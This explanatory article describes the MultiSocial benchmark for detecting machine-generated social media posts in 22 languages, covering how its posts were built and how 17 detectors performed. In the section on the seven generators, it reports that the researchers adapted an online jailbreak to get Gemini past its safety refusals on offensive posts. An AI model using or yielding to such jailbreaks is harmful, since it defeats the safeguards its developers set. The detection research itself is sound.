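# MultiSocial: Dominik Macko's benchmark for detecting machine-generated social media posts

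## What is MultiSocial, and how were its posts made?

MultiSocial is a collection of 472,097 short social media posts for testing programs that try to detect machine-generated text, meaning text produced by a language model. People wrote about 58,000 of the posts, and seven language models produced the rest by rewriting those. The posts are in 22 languages and come from five platforms: Telegram, Twitter (now X), Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Dominik Macko, Jakub Kopál, Robert Moro and Ivan Srba built the collection at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava and used it to compare 17 detection programs. They posted the paper in June 2024, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2025. The published version, *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopál and colleagues, 2025), gives the same totals as the earlier one.

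Macko came to the subject from network engineering. The institute's profile, KInIT's *Dominik Macko*, lists earlier work on energy use and security in the Internet of Things (networked sensors and appliances) and on detecting intrusions in computer networks. MultiSocial's direct predecessor is a news benchmark, *MULTITuDE*. Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) collected 7,992 news articles in 11 languages for it and gave their headlines to eight language models, which produced another 66,089 articles. The team trained detectors on English articles and measured their F1 score, which falls when a detector misses machine-generated texts or raises false alarms. The average was 0.93 on English but 0.69 on the other languages.

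But news articles are long, formal and proofread, and a post on Telegram is usually none of these. The existing social media datasets were little help. TweepFake, from 2021, holds English tweets and predates the current kind of language model. Fox8-23 also holds English tweets, presumably all from ChatGPT. M4GT-Bench covers nine languages, but its only social media texts are English posts from Reddit. Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) created *MultiSocial* to fill that gap. They reasoned that social media are an obvious place to misuse a language model because anyone can reach a wide audience there without an editor. A detector of Macko's later won both parts of a 2025 detection contest at the CLEF conference, and Macko and Kopál (2026) followed with *CEAID*, a benchmark for Central European languages.

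### How to score a detector

A detector scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

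In an invented example, a detector scores eight posts. The four human posts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the four machine posts score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four machine posts and one of the four human posts, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%. With the threshold at 0.75, it flags no human posts but only half of the machine posts.

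Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't need one. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-generated text above a random human one. The eight posts make 16 pairs of one machine and one human post, and the machine post scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

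Plain accuracy would be misleading here because MultiSocial has about seven machine texts for every human one. MULTITuDE also has far more machine texts than human ones, and three of the detectors that Macko and colleagues tested on it in 2023 reached 89% accuracy at the default threshold by flagging every text in the test set as machine-generated.

### Finding posts that people wrote

The human posts come from six existing public collections, two of which cover Twitter. The dataset's record on the research repository Zenodo, *MultiSocial* (2024), describes what each collection contains.

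| Platform | Where the human posts come from | Texts in MultiSocial, human and machine |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 317 million messages from over 27,000 channels; the collectors began with about 300 right-wing extremist and cryptocurrency channels and followed forwarded messages outward | 178,091 |
| Discord | 51 million messages from large and small servers | 107,785 |
| Gab | 22 million posts from a network that attracts alt-right users and conspiracy theorists | 80,968 |
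| Twitter | 1.6 million tweets on mixed subjects and 34,000 on COVID-19 and politics | 74,145 |
| WhatsApp | 300,000 messages from about 178 public groups | 31,108 |

All of this material dates from before 2022, and most of it from before 2020. The team wanted old posts because language models of that time wrote poorly in most languages, so people are more likely to have written them. Anyone who requests the dataset still has to accept that the "human" label may sometimes be wrong.

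Each machine post is a rewrite of a human one, so both have the same subject. This keeps detectors from telling them apart by the events they mention, as they could have if the machine posts had been about 2024 and the human posts about 2018. But because the human posts are old, they don't show how people have written since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, including people who let a model tidy up their own sentences.

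After removing duplicates and anything shorter than three words, the team had over 283 million texts. It then had to identify each text's language, which is hard when a text is short and full of slang. The team first used FastText, a fast language identifier, to label all the texts roughly, and it detected 176 languages. The team used these labels to draw up to 10,000 texts per language and platform, about two million in all. It stripped out links, hashtags and usernames, which carry little information about language, and then ran FastText again along with Polyglot, Lingua and LanguageIdentifier. The team kept a text if two of the four identifiers agreed with high confidence or three agreed with lower confidence.

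From what remained, Macko and colleagues drew up to 1,300 posts for each of the 22 languages on each platform. The first 300 went to the test set and up to 1,000 more to the training set. The total would have been 143,000 posts if every combination of language and platform had had enough, but it was 61,592 because many had few posts. These collections contain little Greek from WhatsApp, for instance.

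### Turning them into machine posts

The team tried three ways of getting a language model to produce a social media post, using ten human posts per language as a pilot:

- Give the model ten human posts and have it write a similar one.
- Take the two longest words of a human post and have the model write a post that includes them.
- Have the model paraphrase a human post.

Each method had a flaw. Models sometimes failed to follow the ten-example prompt, and its output can't be matched one to one with human posts. Two keywords gave so little guidance that the results drifted off topic. Paraphrases stayed too close to the original posts.

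The remedy was to have the model rewrite the human post, then rewrite its own result, and so on. Here is an invented example of three rounds.

- Human post: "cant believe the bus is late AGAIN, 3rd time this week. freezing out here 😩"
- First rewrite: "The bus is late once more, that's three times this week! It's so cold outside 😩"
- Second rewrite: "My bus has failed to arrive on time for the third time this week, and I'm standing in the cold."
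- Third rewrite: "Another delay, the third in a week, has left me waiting at the stop in freezing weather."

To decide how many rounds to run, the team used METEOR and BERTScore to measure how much the results differed from the human posts. METEOR, a standard measure in machine translation, compares texts by the individual words they share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can detect similar meanings expressed in different words. A higher score on either measure means a closer match.

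| Method | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 0.163 | 0.458 |
| Two keywords | 0.050 | 0.537 |
| Paraphrase, 1 round | 0.439 | 0.754 |
| Paraphrase, 2 rounds | 0.266 | 0.682 |
| Paraphrase, 3 rounds | 0.209 | 0.661 |
| Paraphrase, 4 rounds | 0.178 | 0.647 |
| Paraphrase, 5 rounds | 0.151 | 0.636 |

METEOR falls from 0.439 in the first round to 0.209 in the third, and only slowly after that. BERTScore falls much less, which fits the idea that the rounds change the wording but mostly preserve the meaning. However, even the keyword posts score 0.537 on BERTScore, which leaves little room for differences to show. The pilot was also small, and scores varied considerably from post to post.

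A second reason to go beyond one round came from *A Ship of Theseus*, in which Nafis Irtiza Tripto and colleagues, including Macko, had found that a single paraphrase does not reliably change a text's authorship from the person to the machine. They also found that the style converges on the paraphrasing model's after about three rounds. A fourth or fifth round would have added little for the extra computation, since three rounds with seven models and 61,592 posts already required nearly 1.3 million rewrites.

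For the full run, the team told each model to write a text in the given language that was similar to the post but used different words and sentence structure. After every round, they trimmed the result so that it was at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the original. A model had three tries to produce something different from its input, and if it failed, the entry stayed empty.

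### The seven generators

The seven models that wrote the machine posts had all been released by early 2024. The team dropped three other candidates, Falcon-40B, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B, after testing how well each could write news articles in the chosen languages. They ran five of the seven on their own hardware and used GPT-3.5 and Gemini through their makers' paid interfaces.

| Generator | Developer | Mean length in words | METEOR against the human post |
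|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | Cohere For AI | 11.9 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | 71.1 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 20.7 | 0.143 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral AI | 18.8 | 0.152 |
| OPT-IML-Max-30B | Meta | 8.8 | 0.127 |
| Eagle 7B | RWKV project | 22.1 | 0.108 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 17.5 | 0.133 |
| People | | 12.8 | |

Gemini needed different treatment from the other generators. Its safety filters tended to refuse offensive posts, which the dataset includes, so Macko and colleagues adapted a jailbreak circulating online, a prompt designed to get a model past its own refusals. The resulting texts averaged 71 words, compared with 13 for human texts, so the trimming rule evidently did not keep them short. They were also more repetitive, with 73% of the words in a Gemini text distinct, compared with 90% in a human one. A detector trained on such texts could learn to label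 long posts as machine-generated and score well on length alone. The team excluded Gemini from training and threshold setting but kept it in the test set, where it tests the trained detectors on a generator absent from their training data.

The other models' posts don't closely match human posts in length either. On average, posts by Eagle and GPT-3.5 are about eight or nine words longer than those by people, and OPT-IML's are four words shorter. Because the posts are so short, a detector could use these differences as a clue.

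FastText identified the wrong language in 23% of GPT-3.5's posts, more than for any other generator. The model was probably not writing in the wrong language, because the figure for longer news articles was under 1%, the lowest of all the generators. Macko and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 imitated the slang and bad grammar of the original posts better than the other generators did, and that this caused the errors.

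The team then cleaned human and machine posts in the same way, so that detectors couldn't tell them apart by differences in cleaning. They cut every text at 200 words and removed duplicates and texts of fewer than three words. That removed some 3,600 human posts, nearly all of them too short, and left about 58,000. Aya-101 and OPT-IML lost the most texts to empty output, and GPT-3.5 lost the most to duplicates, but each generator still ended up with between 56,000 and 61,300 texts. In a manual check, the team found leftover phrases such as "as an AI model" in about 1% of the data. The published dataset includes these texts, with a label, for anyone studying how generation fails, but the team removed them before running its own experiments.

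The team masked email addresses, usernames and phone numbers, according to the Zenodo record for *MultiSocial*. An automatic classifier rated about 8% of the texts as probably toxic, from 5% on WhatsApp to 10% on Twitter. It is surprising that Twitter had a higher rate than Gab, given Gab's reputation. Access is limited to non-commercial research, and researchers must request it from an institutional address.

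### Where the coverage is thin

"22 languages and five platforms" suggests a full grid, and the training set is far from one.

| Platforms with training posts | Languages |
|---|---|
| All five | English, Spanish, Portuguese |
| Four | Dutch, German, Romanian |
| Three | Polish, Russian |
| Two | Arabic, Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Estonian, Hungarian |
| Telegram only | Chinese, Greek, Ukrainian |
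| None (test set only) | Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Slovak, Slovenian |

The training data doesn't cover the languages in the top row quite evenly. English and Spanish have between 7,500 and 8,000 training texts from every platform, but Portuguese has only 4,354 from WhatsApp, so only English and Spanish allow a fair comparison of platforms. Telegram is the only platform with training posts in all 18 training languages, so it is the natural choice for comparing languages.

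MultiSocial has no Slovak training posts because the collections held too few Slovak posts to fill even the test quota. Scottish Gaelic has 219 test texts, but each post appears in up to eight versions, so these represent only about thirty original posts, too few to support much of a conclusion about the language.

MultiSocial's languages are mostly European. Of the 22, 18 are Indo-European and two, Estonian and Hungarian, are Uralic. The team picked these 20 to suit its research projects and added Arabic and Chinese as unrelated languages for comparison. One project that funded the work was VIGILANT, which builds tools for European law enforcement agencies to investigate disinformation (Spillane, Scarton and colleagues, 2024, *Multilinguality in the VIGILANT project*). An extension of it, described on KInIT's *RobIndAI* project page, concentrates on Central European languages. The selection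 makes sense for those purposes, but it means that MultiSocial has nothing in Hindi, Indonesian, Turkish or Swahili.

Macko and colleagues acknowledge two limits in the machine-generated posts. Seven generators cannot represent the variety of existing models, and new ones arrive every month. They also produced all the posts by three rounds of paraphrasing, and another method might have given different results. The second limit looks more serious. Anyone can add a newer generator by rerunning the published code, but every machine post in the dataset started from something a person had thought of saying, so the dataset doesn't cover posts that a model writes from an instruction alone.

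## How well do detectors recognise short, informal machine-generated posts?

Detectors trained on MultiSocial's posts recognise its machine-generated texts very well, but detectors without that training do much worse. Macko and colleagues compared five statistical, five pre-trained and seven fine-tuned detectors. They left out statistical methods that need many rewrites of each text because these take too much computing.

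### How the three kinds of detector work

A statistical detector needs no training. It runs a text through an ordinary language model and measures how predictable each word is, on the principle that language models choose likelier words than people do. The basic measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. A low log-perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but log-perplexity also depends on the subject. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem. If someone asks ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer has a high log-perplexity under a model that isn't given the request, which suggests a human author.

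Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The denominator, called cross-perplexity, is the average surprise that one model assigns to the other's predictions. It estimates how surprising a machine's own continuation would be at the same points in the text. For example, if both models give "late" an 80% chance of following "the bus is" and "yellow" a 20% chance, the surprise is 0.22 for "late" and 1.61 for "yellow". The expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50, so the ratio is about 0.45 for "late" and 3.2 for "yellow". Binoculars calculates this ratio from averages over the whole text and flags low ratios. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

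Fast-DetectGPT (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar correction. It takes the text's log-probability, subtracts the average for alternative tokens in the same positions, and divides by the standard deviation of those alternatives' log-probabilities. In the paper's tests, machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts close to 0. The other three statistical detectors, DetectLLM-LRR, LLM-Deviation and S5, combine simpler measures, such as a word's probability and its rank among the model's predictions.

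A pre-trained detector is a language model already trained on labelled examples to give machine texts a high score and human texts a low one. OpenAI trained its 2019 RoBERTa detector, for example, to recognise GPT-2 output. Such a detector is ready to use, but it may have learned features specific to its training texts.

The fine-tuned detectors learned in the same way from MultiSocial's training posts. Macko and colleagues started from seven general-purpose models, including Llama-3-8B. They trained six of them with QLoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They also dropped most of the machine posts from training so that there were about as many human posts as machine posts.

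### How the 17 detectors compare

The last column of the table gives macro F1, the average of a detector's F1 scores for machine posts and for human posts. The F1 score for each class combines how often the detector is right when it assigns a post to that class with the share of that class's posts it finds. Averaging the two scores keeps the far more numerous machine posts from dominating the result. For each detector, Macko and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on the training posts.

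| Detector | Kind | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.977 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.977 | 0.869 |
| Aya-101 | Fine-tuned | 0.973 | 0.846 |
| Falcon-rw-1B | Fine-tuned | 0.959 | 0.781 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.784 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 0.955 | 0.784 |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | Fine-tuned | 0.954 | 0.765 |
| BLOOMZ-3B-mixed | Pre-trained | 0.755 | 0.302 |
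| DetectLLM-LRR | Statistical | 0.746 | 0.252 |
| LLM-Deviation | Statistical | 0.745 | 0.250 |
| S5 | Statistical | 0.742 | 0.247 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 0.742 | 0.361 |
| Binoculars | Statistical | 0.725 | 0.282 |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | Pre-trained | 0.718 | 0.342 |
| ruRoBERTa-ruatd-binary | Pre-trained | 0.482 | 0.171 |
| Longformer | Pre-trained | 0.462 | 0.152 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large | Pre-trained | 0.345 | 0.138 |

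The gap between the seven fine-tuned detectors and the rest is far larger than any difference among the seven. The clearest comparison is the base model BLOOMZ-3B, which scores 0.958 after training on MultiSocial and 0.755 after training on other data.

A separate team got a similar result. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained an XLM-RoBERTa model on MultiSocial. It scored an AUC of 0.974 on the benchmark, compared with 0.709 for Binoculars. The team ran Binoculars on a pair of multilingual models because its original Falcon models don't support many of the languages. Binoculars still did no better than in Macko's test, so poor language support is probably not the main reason for its low score.

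Among the fine-tuned detectors, larger models do better. Given a random human post and a random machine-generated one, the three largest, with seven billion parameters or more, rate the human post as more likely to be machine-generated about 2 to 3% of the time, compared with 4 to 5% for the smaller ones. But even the smallest, mDeBERTa, beats every statistical detector by a wide margin, though those use models with at least six billion parameters. Anyone with suitable training posts can therefore get better detection from a much smaller model.

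Three pre-trained detectors score below 0.5, so they usually rate a human post as more likely to be machine-generated than an actual machine post. Macko and colleagues rule out a label mix-up, in which a detector's "human" output is read as "machine", because the results vary too much by language and generator. The Russian detector scores 0.70 on Russian posts and 0.92 on Russian posts by OPT-IML, so its labels must be the right way round. On English posts, OpenAI's detector scores 0.73 for Aya-101 but only 0.14 for Gemini.

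OpenAI's detector may score longer posts as more human, though nobody has tested this. Across all languages, its AUC is highest for posts from OPT-IML (0.49) and Aya-101 (0.43), which are the shortest, and lowest for posts from Gemini (0.21), which are by far the longest.

### What a threshold adds

AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a moderator has to choose one, usually one with few false alarms. The gap between detectors looks even wider at such a threshold. If there are seven machine posts for every human one and each detector wrongly flags exactly 5% of the human test posts, Llama-3-8B's macro F1 of 0.87 corresponds to catching about 93% of machine posts, Fast-DetectGPT's 0.36 to about 29%, and DetectLLM-LRR's 0.25 to about 15%. A detector that flagged nothing would score 0.11. DetectLLM-LRR catches about half as many machine posts as Fast-DetectGPT, even though its AUC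 is slightly higher.

A 5% false positive rate is also lenient, since it means 50,000 wrong flags for every million human posts. Hans and colleagues argue that AUC is inadequate on its own and evaluate detectors at a rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Their detector, Binoculars, still caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at that rate, but those texts were news articles, stories and student essays.

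Thresholds set on longer texts don't carry over well to short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set a Binoculars threshold for 5% false positives on English passages of 200 tokens. When they cut the passages to 10 tokens, the same threshold flagged 29.4% of the human-written ones. With fewer words to average over, the detector's score is noisier and falls on the wrong side of the threshold more often. Macko and colleagues avoided the problem by setting thresholds on MultiSocial's own training posts, which isn't possible without labelled posts from the platform.

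### Differences between platforms

Discord is the easiest platform and Gab the hardest for detectors not trained on MultiSocial. The table gives mean AUCs, and its pre-trained column covers only the two detectors that work.

| Platform | Statistical, all languages | Pre-trained, all languages | Statistical, English | Statistical, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
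| Telegram | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Twitter | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| WhatsApp | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gab | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

At least for the statistical detectors, the evidence that Discord posts are easiest to detect is stronger than the evidence that Gab posts are hardest. Each platform has a different mix of languages, so it is fairer to compare platforms within English or Spanish. Discord posts are easiest in both languages, but the hardest posts are from WhatsApp in English and Twitter in Spanish. Gab is also hardest overall for the fine-tuned detectors, but the gap is small. Llama-3-8B scores 0.95 on Gab, 0.99 on Discord and 0.98 on the rest.

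Detectors do best on Discord, which is odd because its posts are the shortest, with a median of 9 words compared with 18 on Twitter and WhatsApp. Macko and colleagues see no clear effect of length. They speculate that Gab is hard for detectors because of its vulgarity and hate speech, but they don't test this.

Length may still matter indirectly on Discord. DetectLLM-LRR, LLM-Deviation and S5 score 0.93 or 0.94 there, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which correct for how predictable the text should be, score only 0.79. Janga and Zhan found that the average log-likelihood of human text rises steeply with length, while the average Binoculars score stays flat. Longer text therefore looks more machine-generated by the simpler measures. Most of the generators write longer posts than people do, and a few extra words make a big difference to a nine-word post. That length helps the simpler detectors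 is an inference, and it can hardly be the whole explanation, because the same three detectors score 0.87 to 0.89 on Discord posts by OPT-IML, which are shorter on average than people's.

### Differences between languages

The two working pre-trained detectors and the statistical ones do better on English than on all other languages combined, a statistically significant difference. But English isn't always the easiest language, since DetectLLM-LRR scores 0.80 on English, 0.93 on Czech and 0.94 on Hungarian. The statistical detectors do worst on Catalan, scoring 0.61 to 0.69, while the two working pre-trained detectors do reasonably well on it, at 0.76 and 0.79.

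Combining languages lowers the AUC of some detectors. DetectLLM-LRR has an AUC of 0.75 on all languages together but does better in 19 of the 22 languages individually, probably because its scores fall in different ranges in different languages. In an invented example, human posts in one language score 1 and 2 and machine posts 3 and 4, while in another language human posts score 5 and 6 and machine posts 7 and 8. The detector separates human from machine posts perfectly within each language. When the languages are combined, however, the machine posts that scored 3 and 4 fall below the human posts that scored 5 and 6. The AUC drops from 1.0 to 0.75, and no single threshold works for both languages.

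Macko and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though the study didn't test it. The drop is clear for DetectLLM-LRR, LLM-Deviation and S5, whose raw measures depend on how well the underlying model predicts text in a language, but it almost disappears for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Janga and Zhan found the same kind of problem within English. At 50 tokens, one log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages. A moderator using one of the simpler detectors should therefore set a separate threshold for each language.

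The fine-tuned detectors are much more consistent across languages. All seven score at least 0.93 on 17 of the 18 training languages, and 0.90 to 0.96 on the other, Ukrainian. They do worst on Scottish Gaelic, which has no training posts and few test posts, scoring 0.78 to 0.93.

Some of the pattern also shows up with newer generators. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) ran three existing detectors on social media texts by models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The detectors caught the largest share in Hungarian (82%) and the smallest in Ukrainian (72%).

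### Is short, informal text really no obstacle?

Macko and colleagues conclude that short length and informal style don't prevent a detector from learning to recognise machine posts. Their results support this, but under favourable conditions. The training and test posts come from the same platforms, and apart from Gemini's, the machine posts in both sets come from the same generators and the same rewriting prompt. A detector can therefore learn how those six models rewrite posts when given that prompt. Trokhymovych and colleagues' XLM-RoBERTa detector scored 0.974 on MultiSocial but only 0.582 on posts by real Twitter bots.

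Differences in length between human and machine-generated posts could also help detectors. The fine-tuned detectors do slightly worse on Aya-101 and OPT-IML, the two generators with the shortest output. The Llama-3-8B detector scores 0.96 on each, compared with 0.99 on GPT-3.5, Mistral, Vicuna and Eagle. Perhaps these short posts contain too little evidence, but Aya-101's posts are also close to human ones in length and wording, which leaves fewer differences to detect. Testing a detector that uses only word count would show how much length helps.

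Better evidence comes from a dataset in which human and machine messages are closer in length. Trokhymovych and colleagues had two models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users and told them to match the length of the real message. The machine messages averaged 136 characters and the human ones 156. An XLM-RoBERTa detector trained on this data had an AUC of 0.920 on messages of up to 50 characters, 0.976 on those of 50 to 150 and 0.990 on longer ones. The AUC of Binoculars rose from 0.615 on the shortest messages to 0.780 on the longest. So a trained detector can recognise very short posts without much help from length, but it makes several times as many ranking errors on them as on long ones.

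Machine-generated text is also harder to detect in formal writing when it is very short. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained RoBERTa on scientific texts cut to various lengths. RoBERTa's AUC was 0.874 at 25 characters, about four or five English words, and at least 0.998 at 175 characters or more.

Untrained detectors perform poorly on short posts. In Janga and Zhan's tests, Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens but only 13% at 20 tokens, with a separate threshold for each length set to give 5% false positives. Random flagging would have caught 5%. Janga and Zhan calculate that a detector using plain log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, far more than a typical post contains.

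## Does a detector carry over to new languages, platforms and kinds of text?

Detectors trained on MultiSocial usually do somewhat worse in a new language or on a new platform, and clearly worse on news articles. A similar detector did little better than guessing on a mixture of texts from other datasets. The AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98 came from test posts that closely resembled the training posts, so Macko and colleagues also varied the language, platform, kind of text and generator.

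### From one language to another

To isolate the effect of language, the team trained and tested only on Telegram posts. They trained each of the seven models separately on English, Spanish, Russian, and an equal mix of the three. The four training sets were about the same size, each with roughly 1,000 human posts, so the mix didn't have the advantage of more data. The table gives the mean AUC of the seven detectors.

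| Trained on | All test languages | English | Spanish | Russian | Ukrainian | Catalan | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Russian | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mixture | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

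Training on the mixture lowers the score by about 0.01 in each of the three training languages but raises it far more in other languages. Training on a related language also helps, as with Russian for Ukrainian and Spanish for Catalan, but the mixture does just as well on both with a third as many posts in the related language. The mixture helps most with Chinese and Arabic, which are unrelated to all three training languages. Perhaps clues that work in English, Spanish and Russian are less likely to depend on the features of one language.

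Relatedness between languages can't fully explain how well detectors carry over, though. Hungarian is unrelated to English, yet detectors trained only on English score 0.97 on it, slightly more than on English itself. Machine-generated posts in Hungarian may be easy to recognise, since the statistical detectors did very well on them too.

Two groups of models also differ in a way the averages don't show. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, BLOOMZ-3B and Falcon-rw-1B first learned language by predicting the next word. XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa learned from sentences with words masked out, and Aya-101 learned by turning one text into another.

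| Trained on | Next-word models, all languages | Other models, all languages | Next-word models, Chinese | Other models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Mixture | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Nearly all the benefit of mixing goes to the next-word models. For the other three, the differences aren't statistically significant in any language, although a comparison of only three detectors can detect only large differences. Macko and colleagues suggest that these three transfer well because they learned from more than 100 languages before being trained as detectors. But BLOOMZ learned from more than 50 and still behaves like the other next-word models, so the cause is unclear. The choice of model matters a great deal for someone with labelled posts in only one language, because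 the next-word models do much worse than the other three when trained on one language. When trained on all of MultiSocial, they are slightly ahead, with a mean AUC of 0.968 against 0.961.

Mixed training also helped in the earlier news benchmark, MULTITuDE, but the results for English differ. On Telegram posts, training on English does at least as well overall as training on Spanish or Russian. In 2023 Macko and colleagues called English "an inappropriate default" for training, after finding that detectors trained on Spanish news articles beat those trained on English ones even in German and Dutch, which are related to English. On Arabic, English training gave a macro F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.79 for Spanish and 0.85 for Russian. Tripling the number of English articles raised the English score only to 0.56.

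The two studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. The 2023 results used a fixed threshold, so they drop if a new language shifts all of a detector's scores up or down, whereas AUC is unaffected by such a shift. But the 2023 team reported that its main conclusions also held with better thresholds. The generators, base models and kind of text also differed between the studies, and any of these could have changed the result for English.

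When a detector is trained on more languages, a new language is more likely to be close to one of them. The detectors trained on all 18 of MultiSocial's training languages score 0.95 to 0.98 on Slovak, a language outside the 18 but close to Czech, which is among them. They score 0.88 to 0.95 on Irish, which has no close relative among the 18.

### From one platform to another

To test transfer between platforms, Macko and colleagues used only English and Spanish posts. They trained detectors on each platform separately and on an equal mix of all five, again keeping the total number of posts the same. The table gives mean AUCs for the seven detectors.

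| Trained on | All test platforms | Telegram | WhatsApp | Twitter | Gab | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gab | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Twitter | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| WhatsApp | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Discord | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

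Discord is the worst platform to train on. A detector trained on Discord rates a random machine-generated tweet as more likely to be human than a random human one 18% of the time, compared with 5% for a detector trained on Telegram. Yet detectors trained on any platform do very well on Discord posts. This may be because Discord's machine-generated posts contain an easy clue, such as their extra length, and a detector trained on them learns little else. Gab's posts are the hardest to classify, but detectors trained on them rank at least 91% of such pairs correctly on every platform.

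*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, shows a similar asymmetry. A detector trained on news averaged 87% accuracy on the other kinds of text, while one trained on questions and answers averaged 80%, and only 62% on legal texts. Literature was the hardest kind to classify, at 78%, but a detector trained on it averaged 85% on the other kinds, so accuracy in one direction is a poor guide to accuracy in the other.

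Detectors trained on Telegram posts alone do as well as those trained on all five platforms combined, with no statistically significant difference on any platform. Macko and colleagues guess that this is because Telegram posts vary widely in length and form. They haven't tested this, though they could by training on a narrower selection of Telegram posts. Without knowing the reason, it's risky to assume that another collection of Telegram posts would work equally well. Training on a mix of platforms is safer because it doesn't depend on picking the right one in advance.

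The experiments don't show that Telegram has "the best cross-lingual capability", as the paper's introduction claims. The language experiment used only Telegram posts, so it can't compare platforms. The evidence for Telegram comes from tests of transfer between platforms, in two languages.

In both experiments, though, the generators and the rewriting prompt stayed the same, so a detector could keep relying on the traces they left in the text.

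### From posts to news articles

News articles are a harder test because their length, their style and how the models generated them all differ from the training posts. Macko and colleagues extended MULTITuDE's articles to MultiSocial's languages and ran all 17 detectors on them without further training. The first test used articles from the same six generators as the training posts, and the second used articles from Llama-2-70B, which generated none of those posts.

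| Detector | Kind | Posts | News, same generators | News, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.977 | 0.927 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.977 | 0.899 | 0.861 |
| Aya-101 | Fine-tuned | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.857 |
| Falcon-rw-1B | Fine-tuned | 0.959 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | Fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.707 | 0.652 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 0.955 | 0.831 | 0.793 |
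| mDeBERTa-v3-base | Fine-tuned | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.887 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 0.742 | 0.810 | 0.924 |
| Binoculars | Statistical | 0.725 | 0.830 | 0.905 |

The gap between the best and worst fine-tuned detectors is only 0.023 on social media posts, but 0.22 on news from the same generators. BLOOMZ and mDeBERTa score almost the same on MultiSocial, but on news BLOOMZ drops by 0.25 and mDeBERTa by only 0.05. Anyone choosing a detector by its MultiSocial score alone could easily pick one that fails on other kinds of text.

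With the unseen generator, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars overtake every fine-tuned detector. Much of the reversal comes from the statistical detectors improving. Fast-DetectGPT gains 0.11 between the two news tests, while the best fine-tuned score falls by 0.04. Articles by Llama-2, the unseen generator, seem unusually easy for statistical detectors to identify. In Macko and Kopál's Central European data, Fast-DetectGPT scores 0.97 on them, compared with 0.85 on news articles overall. A different unseen generator might have left the fine-tuned detectors ahead, so this result doesn't show that untrained methods are the better choice against new models.

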